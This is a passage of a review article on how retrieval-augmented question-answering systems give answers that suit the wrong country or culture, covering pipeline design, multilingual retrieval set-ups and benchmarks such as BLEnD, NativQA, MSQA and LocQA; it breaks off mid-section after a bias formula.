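# Cultural and linguistic misalignment in retrieval-augmented question answering

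## What the failure is, and how a retrieval-augmented system works

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a question by fetching documents and having a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, write an answer from them. Many everyday questions have a different right answer in each country, and a system can give the answer for the wrong country. For example, in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, the multiple-choice question "What is the most popular sport team in Ethiopia?" The options were coffee, LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. The model picked Real Madrid, but the right option was "coffee", which stands for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

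The question comes from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) put the same questions to people in 16 countries and regions. The most common answer in each place was taken as the right one, and the wrong options came from answers given elsewhere. Every wrong option is therefore right for people somewhere else. LG Twins play baseball in Seoul, and Persepolis is a football club in Tehran. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues attribute Gemini's choice to how often Real Madrid appears in text about popular teams. This is a guess, and the wording may also have played a part, since "coffee" on its own looks like the drink. Gemini gave that answer without searching. When it could use Google Search, it answered correctly. Retrieval is meant to fix such errors, but it works only if the search returns documents about the right place.

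Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition using an enlarged BLEnD, in which some teams came close to a perfect score on the Ethiopian questions. The organisers suspect that Gemini and GPT-5 were trained on the benchmark, which has been public since 2024. They also collected new answers from places the original had left out, and the gap between countries there is still wide. On open-ended questions in English, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave an accepted answer to 85% of those about Singapore and 43% of those about Morocco.

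### What counts as cultural misalignment

The error in the Ethiopian case is cultural misalignment. The answer is fluent, on topic and often true elsewhere, but wrong for the user's locale, meaning the country, region or community for which it has to be right. *CORAL* (Lee, Song and Kang, 2026) describes the same failure in retrieved documents, which can be "semantically relevant yet culturally misaligned", and attributes it to what it calls retrieval-condition misalignment, roughly a search in the wrong collection or with the wrong wording.

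Invented facts are a different problem from cultural misalignment. When asked to name the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan, GPT-4 answered "Ruslan Cfrov", and Myung and colleagues report that no famous player has that name. This answer is false in every country, so a check against any decent reference work would catch it. The same check could miss a culturally misaligned answer such as "Real Madrid", because it would confirm that Real Madrid is a very popular team.

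The failure also differs from poor translation. *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch, 2025) gives the example of a Spanish question about who wrote variations on "Campanita del lugar", a Spanish title for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". Google's translation software turned the title into "Tinkerbell of the Place", and the English search returned pages on Peter Pan and "Jingle Bells". The system lost the question's meaning in translation, but the user's locale was irrelevant because the answer is Mozart everywhere.

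When the failure is offensive content, the question may have no correct local answer. In one test that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used, the model is told that a person is "a fighter" and asked whether this person is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The only acceptable reply is that one cannot tell, and a model that picks a nationality endorses a stereotype.

A wrong answer can reflect another country in its vocabulary as well as its facts. Myung and colleagues had people classify GPT-4's wrong answers, and "different country's view" was one of the categories. For North Korea, the other country was mostly South Korea; for Azerbaijan, it was often a neighbour in the Caucasus. Answers about these two places also had the highest rate of unnatural language. Some of the answers about Azerbaijan were in Turkish, and about 18% of those about North Korea used words that only South Koreans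 use.

### From the question to the answer

A RAG system passes a question through several components, and information about place can drop out at each of them.

The user's question may not specify a country. If someone asks "What do children eat for lunch at school?" and the system doesn't add the user's location, the only clue to the country in later steps is the language of the question. Many systems also rewrite the question into a shorter search query, which can drop a place name or a local word.

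An embedding model then converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The same model has already converted every document in the corpus, the collection that the system can search. Each embedding has to represent the topic, the place and everything else about a text, and the place may make up only a little of it. Multilingual embedding models weaken the information about place further because they are designed to give a Korean sentence and its English translation nearly the same embedding. This makes it harder to use the language of a question as a clue to place, such as that a question in Korean probably comes from Korea.

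The retriever, the component that finds candidate documents, compares the query with each document. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the two embeddings, q · d is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are their lengths. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Place is only one of the things that contribute to the sum, so the formula cannot require a document to match on place.

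As a made-up example, suppose that an embedding has three entries, for popular sports teams, Ethiopia and Spain. The Ethiopian question is (3, 1, 0). A page about Real Madrid's fans is (3, 0, 1), and a page about Ethiopian Coffee that deals mostly with the club's home city is (1, 2, 0). The Real Madrid page scores 0.90 and the Ethiopian Coffee page 0.71. Without Ethiopia, the question becomes (3, 0, 0) and the scores are 0.95 and 0.45. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, although they have hundreds or thousands of entries and none has such a clear label.

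The retriever keeps the k documents with the highest scores, the "top k". Ranaldi and colleagues fetched 50 for each question. At that setting, a local page ranked 51st can't affect the answer, because the retriever doesn't pass it on to later components. If nobody wrote a local page, the retriever still returns the k nearest documents it has, however poorly they match the question.

A slower model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates and keeps the best few, typically by reading the question and each candidate together. Ranaldi and colleagues cut 50 candidates to five at this stage. A reranker can correct some of the retriever's mistakes, since a passage about Spain is easier to reject when read alongside a question that names Ethiopia. But it can only choose from what the retriever found, and if it was trained to favor full and clear treatment of a topic, it may well drop a local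 page with little detail.

Finally, the generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives the remaining passages, the question and an instruction to answer from the passages. A passage may not mention which country it describes. When the passages contain little relevant information, the generator may rely on what it learned from its training data, where the football club Real Madrid appears far more often than the club Ethiopian Coffee. Grounding, which means basing the answer on retrieved text, guards against invention better than against misalignment, because an answer can follow its sources exactly and still describe a country other than the user's.

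### Four ways to search in several languages

When the question is in Amharic or Korean, the designer also has to decide which languages to search. Ranaldi and colleagues compare four set-ups, which have become the usual baselines.

One approach is to translate the question into English and search English documents (tRAG, for "translation RAG"). This gives the system the largest collection to search. The copy of Wikipedia that Ranaldi and colleagues used has about 41 million entries in English, against 767,000 in Bengali and 124,000 in Telugu. The answer then depends on the quality of the translation, as the Tinkerbell case shows, and on somebody having described local life in English.

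A system can also search only in the language of the question (monoRAG), which favours documents by people who share the user's language and perhaps the user's surroundings. According to *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this works for languages with plenty of text but is of little use, or even harmful, for the others, since the relevant information probably exists only in other languages. That reasoning suits facts of worldwide interest, but local facts, such as what people in one district serve at weddings, may be recorded only in the local language or not at all.

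A pooled corpus (MultiRAG) ranks documents in many languages together. This gives the search the widest range of sources, but the generator then has to read passages in a mix of languages. For a Korean question about who made the song "Barbie Girl", the search returned an English passage that named the band Aqua, along with Korean passages about Barbie films. Meta's Llama-3-8B answered that Mozart had composed the songs with help from pop producers.

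The remaining set-up, CrossRAG, searches the same pool but translates the retrieved passages into English before passing them to the generator. With this set-up, Llama-3-8B answered "Aqua". The drawback is a second round of machine translation, which may replace local terms with more generic ones and hides each passage's original language, a clue to where it came from.

Ranaldi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Command-R and Llama-3-8B in late 2024, and the wider search improved accuracy for all three. For GPT-4o, searching in the question's own language added 8.9 points over no retrieval, pooling documents from several languages added another 5.4, and translating the retrieved documents added another 3.5. But their test sets were derived from English ones, and many of the questions have the same answer everywhere, such as how many queens England has had. Lee and colleagues later ran the same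 set-ups on questions about local life, using a small generator (Llama-3.2-3B) and Wikipedia in 13 languages. Their questions came from BLEnD and from CLIcK, a set of exam-style questions on Korean culture. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Set-up | BLEnD, all languages | BLEnD, low-resource languages | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 62.1 | 55.7 | 48.1 |
| Translate question, search English | – | – | 56.1 |
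| Search the question's language | 63.9 | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| Search a pooled corpus | 63.5 | 56.5 | 50.8 |
| Search a pooled corpus, translate the results | 64.3 | 57.8 | 53.8 |

The multiple-choice questions in BLEnD are already in English, so there is no separate result for translating them first. On that benchmark, no set-up scores much more than two points above the model answering without retrieval, and pooling no longer leads searching a single language. One likely reason is that the questions are about habits that encyclopedias seldom record. More surprisingly, the Korean column shows that searching in English worked better for Korean culture than searching in Korean. English Wikipedia may cover the exam topics well, or such a small model may read English better than Korean. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against assuming that the local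 language is always the better one to search.

### What "low-resource" means

The low-resource column follows a classification from 2020. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues) sorted about 2,500 languages by how many labelled datasets each had in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it had, as a measure of unlabelled text.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
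|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic, Cherokee | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Amharic, Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Korean, Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

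The sorting does not depend on how many people speak a language. In Joshi and colleagues' comparison, Dutch, with about 29 million native speakers, had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogue entries, while Somali, with about 18 million, had 5,500 articles and two entries. Amharic, an Ethiopian language with some 22 million speakers, is only in class 2. Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, is in class 1 with Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 speakers.

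*Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) shows that datasets and software have gone mostly to languages with official backing and many speakers, while small and endangered languages get almost none. Having many speakers makes resources more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

The label "low-resource" is also looser than the table suggests. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found no agreed definition. Some papers meant a shortage of data, others a shortage of speakers, experts or basic software. Languages in the same class can have different needs. Cherokee has good digital support but only about 2,000 speakers, whereas Greenlandic has weaker digital support and is the official language of its country. Lee and colleagues count classes 1 and 2 as low-resource, while Ranaldi and colleagues use each language's share of Wikipedia and of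 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so "low-resource" results from the two studies may not cover the same kind of language.

### Language, country and culture

Even a perfect measure of a language's resources would not show which place a question is about. In an example from *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, and the right advice can differ for each. Researchers still use language as a proxy for culture, largely because the language of a question is always available, while few questions specify a country. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in language technology and concluded that the makers of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on established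 frameworks from social science.

Countries are also a rough stand-in for cultures. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises BLEnD and several other benchmarks for using national categories that hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences within a country. BLEnD does treat West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria separately, but most of its categories are whole countries, and typically five people answered each question. Supporters of a rival Ethiopian club could reasonably dispute the answer "coffee". Ousidhoum and colleagues concede that national borders are narrower than what an anthropologist means by culture, and say they used them to make the work feasible.

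In a RAG system, the stand-in for culture determines which documents count as local. North and South Korea share a language, but GPT-4 scored almost 32 points lower on short questions about the North than on those about the South. Restricting the search to Korean-language documents would not keep South Korean habits out of an answer about North Korea.

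## How researchers test whether an answer fits the place

To measure how often a system gives the answer for the wrong place, researchers need questions paired with the correct local answers. They either translate an English set of questions or collect questions from people and documents in each place. A system can do well on a translated test and still fail local users.

### Tests translated from English

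*MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020) uses 10,000 English questions that real users typed into a search engine and that bilingual translators put into 25 other languages. One question is who produces the most pistachios in the world. The answer is Iran in all 26 languages, and MKQA stores it as a single entry in Wikidata, an open database that also supplies the name for Iran in each language.

Longpre and colleagues wanted the questions in MKQA to have the same answer everywhere so that they could compare scores between languages. If Korean and Arabic speakers each write their own questions, a lower score in Korean may only mean that the Korean questions are harder. In TyDi QA, an earlier set written by native speakers, the share of questions that could be answered from the supplied passages ranged from 22% in Korean to 69% in Arabic. MKQA therefore uses mostly questions whose answers do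 not depend on place. After graders checked a little over 1% of the data, Longpre and colleagues estimated that local context makes fewer than 4% of the answers wrong.

Those few exceptions are the cases that matter for cultural misalignment. The television show "Man vs. Food" has eight seasons in English but five in the German version, and a character in "Finding Nemo" may have a different voice actor in Germany. If the stored answer is eight, a system that tells a German viewer "five" is marked wrong. Longpre and colleagues count such items as faults in the data, which is reasonable given their purpose. But a good MKQA score is therefore no evidence that a system can pick the right country, and on a handful of questions a system scores better by giving the answer for the wrong one.

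MMLU, a set of almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has the opposite problem, because many of its questions depend on place, usually the United States. According to *Global MMLU* (2024), 28% of the questions require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those, 86.5% concern Western culture, and 73.9% of the Western ones concern the United States, which comes to nearly a fifth of the whole test. Translating a question about American law into Arabic doesn't change its answer, so a model that reads Arabic and knows American law can answer it correctly without knowing anything about an Arab country.

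So MKQA leaves out nearly all the questions where cultural misalignment could occur, while in MMLU the American answer is often the correct one in every language. This may partly explain why retrieval helped so much more in Ranaldi and colleagues' tests than on BLEnD, though the models also differed.

### BLEnD: the same questions, different answers

BLEnD uses the same questions for all 16 countries and regions it covers, but the answers can differ by place. At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. Myung and colleagues removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They replaced "your country" with the name of each place and had native speakers translate the questions into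 the local language.

Native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the place then gave up to three short answers to each question. Myung and colleagues could not find enough such speakers for North Korea. Reviewers merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed" and removed answers to misread questions. The result is 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages and about 37,600 multiple-choice questions in English.

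This design gives comparable questions and local answers, but the respondents often disagreed. On average, the most common answer had 3.16 votes out of five, so the answer treated as correct is often one that three people gave. A shared list of questions also fits some places better than others. People in Northern Nigeria said "I don't know" about 1.9 times per question, and people in South Korea about 0.4 times. Most of these responses were to questions about sports and holidays, probably because some of those sports and holidays mean little outside the places that proposed them.

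Myung and colleagues tested 16 language models in 2024. The models averaged 79% on short questions about the United States in English and 12% on short questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The lower score reflects the models' weak Amharic as well as gaps in their knowledge of Ethiopia, since they did better in English on questions about places with low-resource languages.

Wrong answers can also be stereotypes of the place. Reviewers judged 48% of the wrong answers they examined from GPT-4 about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. When asked about food in West Java, GPT-4 often answered "seblak", a famous dish from the region, regardless of the question. This is the reverse of the Real Madrid error because the answer fits the place but not the question.

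Scores on the multiple-choice version are higher, partly because the right answer is always among the four options. A model that would never come up with "coffee" as an Ethiopian sports team can still choose it by ruling out the other three, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Myung and colleagues also left out questions without a typical answer, which makes the remaining ones easier. Still, models nearly always did badly on multiple choice for the same countries where they did badly on short answers in English (the correlation was 0.98). The multiple-choice scores are therefore adequate for comparing countries but a poor guide to how often a user in a given country would get a right answer.

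### NativQA: each place asks its own questions

Hasan, Hasanain and colleagues (2024), in *NativQA*, collected separate questions for each place. They asked native speakers to write 10 to 50 queries on each of 18 topics, of the kind they would type into a search engine, from the standpoint of residents of a particular city or region, such as Doha, Dhaka, Kathmandu or Istanbul. The instructions included the example "Does Qatar have beaches?"

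GPT-4 wrote ten similar queries for each original query. Software then sent them all to Google and collected the "People also ask" box, which lists related questions, each with an extracted answer and a link to its source. It fed the related questions back into Google for three to seven rounds. Annotators rated the websites for reliability, and question-answer pairs from unreliable sites were removed. For the test questions in some of the languages, two annotators also checked each answer against the linked page and completed it where necessary.

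This process expanded about 14,400 starting queries into 154,725 question-answer pairs, of which 72,022 were kept. They cover Arabic, Assamese, Bangla, English, Hindi, Nepali and Turkish. The NativQA project's website now gives the size as more than 64,000 pairs. A follow-up, the *NativQA Framework* (2025), uses a starting query and a location code to run the collection for other places. In a trial covering 39 locations in 24 countries, it gathered over 300,000 pairs.

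The losses were very uneven. Hasan and colleagues kept 13,720 of 16,328 pairs in Hindi, but only 572 of 21,009 in Assamese and 581 of 11,503 in Nepali. The main reason was that Google had answered the Assamese and Nepali queries in Hindi or English, and they discarded pairs in the wrong language. This is a version of the problem their test is meant to detect, and it left them with the least test material in two of the languages where a test is most needed. Because every answer comes from a web page, NativQA also cannot include local knowledge that nobody has put online, whereas BLEnD's respondents could report it.

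In both tests, the question usually makes clear which place it concerns. BLEnD questions include the place's name, and "Does Qatar have beaches?" has the same answer wherever the user lives. A good score therefore shows that a system can answer questions about a named place, but not how it responds when no place is named. LocQA, another dataset, covers that case.

### Questions from exams and local documents

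Exams are a convenient source of local questions because they come with established answers. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) used Korean material for CLIcK, and Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2025) used regional exams in 44 languages for INCLUDE. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) built MultiLoKo around local knowledge in 31 languages.

Questions from a local source are not always about the local culture, though. A chemistry question from an Indonesian exam has the same answer in Norway. For *The Masked Advantage* (2026), native speakers reviewed questions from INCLUDE and several national exam collections and kept only those about their own culture. The resulting test has three parts for each of 13 languages: cultural questions in the local language, the same questions in English, and culture-free questions in the local language. If a model does badly on the cultural questions in Telugu, a low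 score on the culture-free questions suggests that its Telugu is weak, while a low score on the English version suggests that it lacks knowledge about the place.

*CUS-QA* (2025), which covers Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, takes its questions from Wikipedia pages that exist only in the local language and pages about things located in the corresponding country. The first kind is especially useful for testing retrieval, because a search of English Wikipedia will not find the source page.

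Test questions also depend on whether their writers have seen a passage first. In many older datasets, people read a passage and then wrote a question about it. They tended to borrow its words, which makes it easy for a retriever to match the two. For *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a dataset for West Asia and North Africa that includes Azerbaijani and Tajik, people wrote down what they were curious about without having seen a passage, so their questions are closer to those people ask a search system.

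### MSQA: a test of recent models

The first BLEnD and NativQA results come from 2024 models. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 newer models in July 2026. They wrote 1,064 questions in 11 language groups, six Asian (Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Thai) and five European (English, French, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish). Annotators worked from sources in each language, including national libraries, legal databases, regional forums and folklore websites. Every question has one short answer that does not change over time. One Malay question is how many times mourners among the Murut Kolor people strike a gong at the end of a burial, for a man and for a woman.

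Each model answered every question five times in the question's own language, without a search. The ranking score, F, combines the share of all questions answered correctly (CO) with the share of attempted questions answered correctly (CGA):

F = 2 · CO · CGA / (CO + CGA)

A model loses points for declining to answer as well as for answering wrongly. The table shows the scores of the seven best models and the worst one, in percent.

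| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.4 | 1.6 | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 49.7 | 2.8 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.9 | 9.8 | 65.3 | 26.2 |

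In an earlier round with 15 models, the margin of error was about 2.5 points either way, so the order of the three models near 50 means little. Gemini's 13-point lead is far outside that margin, but the way Chen and colleagues chose the questions may have widened the lead. They tried out candidate questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, then reviewed the ones the models answered too easily and revised or replaced some of them. This would tend to lower the scores of later models from the same three families, while Gemini and Claude were not used in the screening.

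A model's rank on general factual tests did not reliably predict its rank on MSQA. Qwen 3.5 Plus ranked second among the models compared on both SimpleQA, an English test of short facts, and its Chinese counterpart, but eighth on MSQA. GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on SimpleQA but third on MSQA.

The published results include no model released after July 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, since GPT's score rose from 45.4 with GPT-5.2 to 50.9 with GPT-5.4 and 55.6 with GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek's rose ten points between V3.2 and V4-Pro. But Claude's score fell almost four points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and the scores by language show an odd pattern.

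| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Doubao 2.0 Pro (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 56.8 | 43.9 | 11.3 | 55.7 |
| French | 79.7 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 48.0 |
| Indonesian | 62.9 | 48.5 | 61.3 | 42.6 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 34.0 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 35.5 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Thai | 71.0 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 30.9 |
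| Russian | 77.1 | 59.0 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 52.1 |
| Malay | 70.4 | 39.6 | 39.1 | 33.4 |

Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 in Portuguese and Indonesian but much worse in Chinese, Thai and Russian. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven cultural coverage. A more likely explanation is that the model declined to answer. It did so on 38.8% of all questions, more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, and there is no obvious reason why a new version would have lost most of the old one's knowledge about Thailand. Opus 4.7 also gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models. Declining to answer lowers F, but it is arguably better for the user than a fluent answer about the wrong country.

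Doubao's results fit the uneven-coverage explanation better. It scores close to Gemini in Chinese but about half as much in Japanese and Korean, and it rarely declines to answer. Chen and colleagues call this the locality effect, meaning that models do best on the cultures that probably make up most of their training data.

To check the effect on a smaller scale, the researchers gave the 84 French questions to two models of equal size. CroissantLLM, trained largely on French, scored 13.1% (11 questions), while Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model, scored 3.6% (three questions). These counts are so small that the difference is suggestive at most.

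Comparing languages within a column is riskier than comparing models within a row. Gemini scores lowest in Japanese, one of the world's best-resourced languages, but the Japanese set includes more of the hard historical and religious questions, while the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier. Most languages also have only 80 to 95 questions, so the margin of error would be roughly nine points.

One language can also cover several countries. The Portuguese set has questions about both Brazil and Portugal, and the English set includes a question about New Zealand, so a single score per language may not show that a model knows one country but not another. Similarly, BLEnD's country scores don't show differences within a country.

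MSQA's larger gap is its choice of languages, which leaves out Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. All 11 of its languages are in class 3 or above in Joshi and colleagues' classification, so none is low-resource in Lee and colleagues' sense. The scores come from languages with fairly good coverage and would probably be lower for Amharic or Assamese.

### Confidence and kinds of error

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Chen and colleagues therefore asked models to add a confidence from 0 to 100 to each answer, and sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence. The expected calibration error measures how far confidence and accuracy lie apart:

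ECE = Σₖ (|Bₖ| / n) · |acc(Bₖ) − conf(Bₖ)|

Here Bₖ is the set of answers in bin k, n is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on every question and it gets 40% right, all its answers fall into one bin and the error is 55 points.

Most of the models were only 20% to 50% accurate even when they reported more than 90% confidence. The calibration error was 39.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 34.1 points, which Chen and colleagues describe as reasonable, though it is still a very large gap. Some retrieval systems search only when the model's confidence seems low, so on questions like these they would often skip searches they needed.

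Asking a model the same question several times helps only in part. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right and how often all were. The gap between the two counts was wide, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether it is right.

Of the wrong answers, 47.3% named a wrong practice, belief or symbol. Another 21.1% confused historical events or dates, and 19.0% missed a local term or idiom. The rest were mostly wrong numbers, literal readings of fixed expressions, and mistaken laws or institutions. The first group was the largest for all 21 models. According to Chen and colleagues, these errors often arise when a model recognises the region or topic but picks a more globally familiar substitute, which is close to what happened with Real Madrid.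 But the group also includes mix-ups between two customs of the same country, so the 47.3% does not measure how often models answered for the wrong place.

Some of the errors may be in the test itself. Chen and colleagues print a sample question about when Brazil became a kingdom united with Portugal. They give the answer as 1916, but it happened in 1815. One bad item among 1,064 does not change the ranking. The mistake is still surprising, because both language models and people checked the questions, and it shows how hard it is to verify local facts in 11 languages.

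### Does English or a web search help?

Chen and colleagues searched for English web pages that answered the 913 non-English questions and found direct evidence for only 43 of them (4.7%). Their search could have missed some pages, but the figure suggests that local documents are the only direct source for most of these facts, so a system usually couldn't find them by translating the question and searching in English.

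They then compared four ways of answering. They do not say which model produced these scores.

| | No search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Question in its original language | 21.1 | 25.9 |
| Question translated into English | 25.5 | 25.8 |

Translating the question added no information but raised the score by 4.4 points. The model had probably learned some of the facts but could not recall them from a question in another language. Web search raised the score by 4.8 points for the original questions and by only 0.3 for the translated ones. With search, both versions scored almost the same, even though so few English pages contain the answer. The English queries may have returned pages in other languages too. Search in either language may also have mostly helped the model recall what it had already learned, and seldom supplied a missing fact.

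In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave several models results from the same web search. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained four to five points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek had answered 39.0% correctly in the main test, so the scores from the two experiments are not comparable. The researchers could not connect Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, to this search system. They suggest that search engines index local pages poorly and that models make poor use of the pages they get. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and it is weak evidence about web search in general because it covers only one search system and a few models.

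### Who marks the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but users of a RAG system get written ones, and the simplest way to mark those is to compare words. For BLEnD's short-answer questions, software strips word endings and checks the model's answer against answers from local people. Myung and colleagues concede that this method marks some right answers wrong because it cannot allow for every form of a word. Word forms are harder to handle in some languages than in others, so part of the gap in scores between countries may come from the marking.

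Hasan and colleagues' results show that word-matching scores can be badly misleading. They scored GPT-4o's answers with BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of how many words an answer shares with a reference text. GPT-4o's BLEU score was about the same in Hindi (0.337) as in English from Dhaka (0.325), but its ROUGE score was about a fifth as high in Hindi (0.056 against 0.276) and almost zero in Nepali (0.005). ROUGE scores also collapse in Arabic, Bangla and Assamese, but not in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet. The cause is probably software that cannot split non-Latin scripts into words properly. A reader who saw only the ROUGE scores would conclude that GPT-4o could hardly answer in Nepali. For this reason, CUS-QA also uses human judgments of a set of answers to find out which automatic measures can be trusted.

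MSQA uses a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge. It receives the reference answer and decides whether a model's answer contains it, allowing for spelling variants and translated names. Gemini was also one of the models tested and scored highest, so it could have favoured its own answers. To check the judge, Chen and colleagues had people mark 600 answers from three of the models. The judge agreed with them on 98% overall, with the lowest agreement in Malay (95.5%). Agreement was similar for answers from Gemini (98.0%), GPT-5.4 (98.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (97.5%). The sample had no English or Chinese answers and cannot rule out a slight bias, but errors this small could not produce Gemini's 13-point lead.

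Checking for one short fact is still much easier than judging a paragraph written from several passages. For longer answers, Thakur, Kazi and colleagues (2024) built MIRAGE-Bench, which works as an automatic arena. Two language models answer the same question from the same passages, and a strong model picks the better answer. A standard formula for paired contests, the Bradley–Terry model, then turns the wins and losses into one strength score β for each system:

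P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

Two systems of equal strength each win half the time, and the larger the difference in β, the more likely the stronger system is to win. Because judging every pair with a strong model is expensive, Thakur and colleagues trained a small model to predict the outcome from cheaper measurements, such as whether the answer is in the right language and cites the right passages. They tested the small model by comparing its ranking of the systems with the strong model's. If the strong model picks a polished answer about the wrong country, the small model will learn to do the same.

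Researchers therefore have to compare the automatic judges with people. For MEMERAG, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) took questions that native speakers had written in their own languages and had language models answer them from retrieved passages. Native-speaking annotators then marked whether each answer was faithful to the passages and relevant to the question. Researchers can score an automatic judge against these labels.

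However, faithfulness and relevance don't measure whether an answer fits the user's locale. An accurate summary of a page about the wrong country is faithful, and a judge who doesn't know where the user lives would also call it relevant. To catch the error, the judge would need the user's locale and a record of what is true there. So far, tests supply such a record mainly for short answers.

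## When the question does not say which place is meant

People who ask about the legal drinking age, an emergency number or the start of the school year rarely name their country. A question-answering system then has to infer the country from other clues or use a default before it fetches any documents.

Recent commercial models can usually aim an answer at the right country when they are given it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions such as which mobile carriers are reliable. Without any information about the user, only 8% to 11% of the answers were aimed at the user's country. When the researchers supplied the country, at least 99% were. Another language model judged which country each answer was aimed at but did not check the details, so some of those answers may have been wrong. Without a country, the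 models mostly answered for the United States or another Western setting instead of asking which country was meant.

Small models may not adjust their answers even when the prompt names the country. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, paired the same English question across two countries and counted how often a model came to favour the right answer for both. When the prompt named the country, a 3-billion-parameter model did so for 21% of 1,700 pairs. An otherwise identical model, whose training documents were labelled with their website, country and continent, did so for 24%. These were research models trained only on news, so the results are weak evidence about commercial products.

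### LocQA: questions that leave out the country

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) introduces LocQA, a dataset for finding out which country a model assumes when a question doesn't name one. Its 44 questions, such as "When does the fiscal year start?", avoid phrases like "your country" and have short factual answers, most of which vary by country. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the answers for countries where at least a million people speak the language natively, and a second annotator checked their work. The translations had to be as vague as the originals. In Hebrew, for example, annotators used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" would have revealed that the question was about Israel.

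LocQA's 12 languages yield 49 language-country combinations and 2,156 answers. Spanish covers 20 countries, English and French seven each, and Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese one each. LocQA doesn't include Amharic, Bengali or Swahili, so it provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

Mor-Lan and colleagues measure the pull towards the United States separately from the pull towards one country within a language. The first measure, global bias, covers the 11 languages other than English:

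B_US = P_obs(US answer) − P_exp(US answer)

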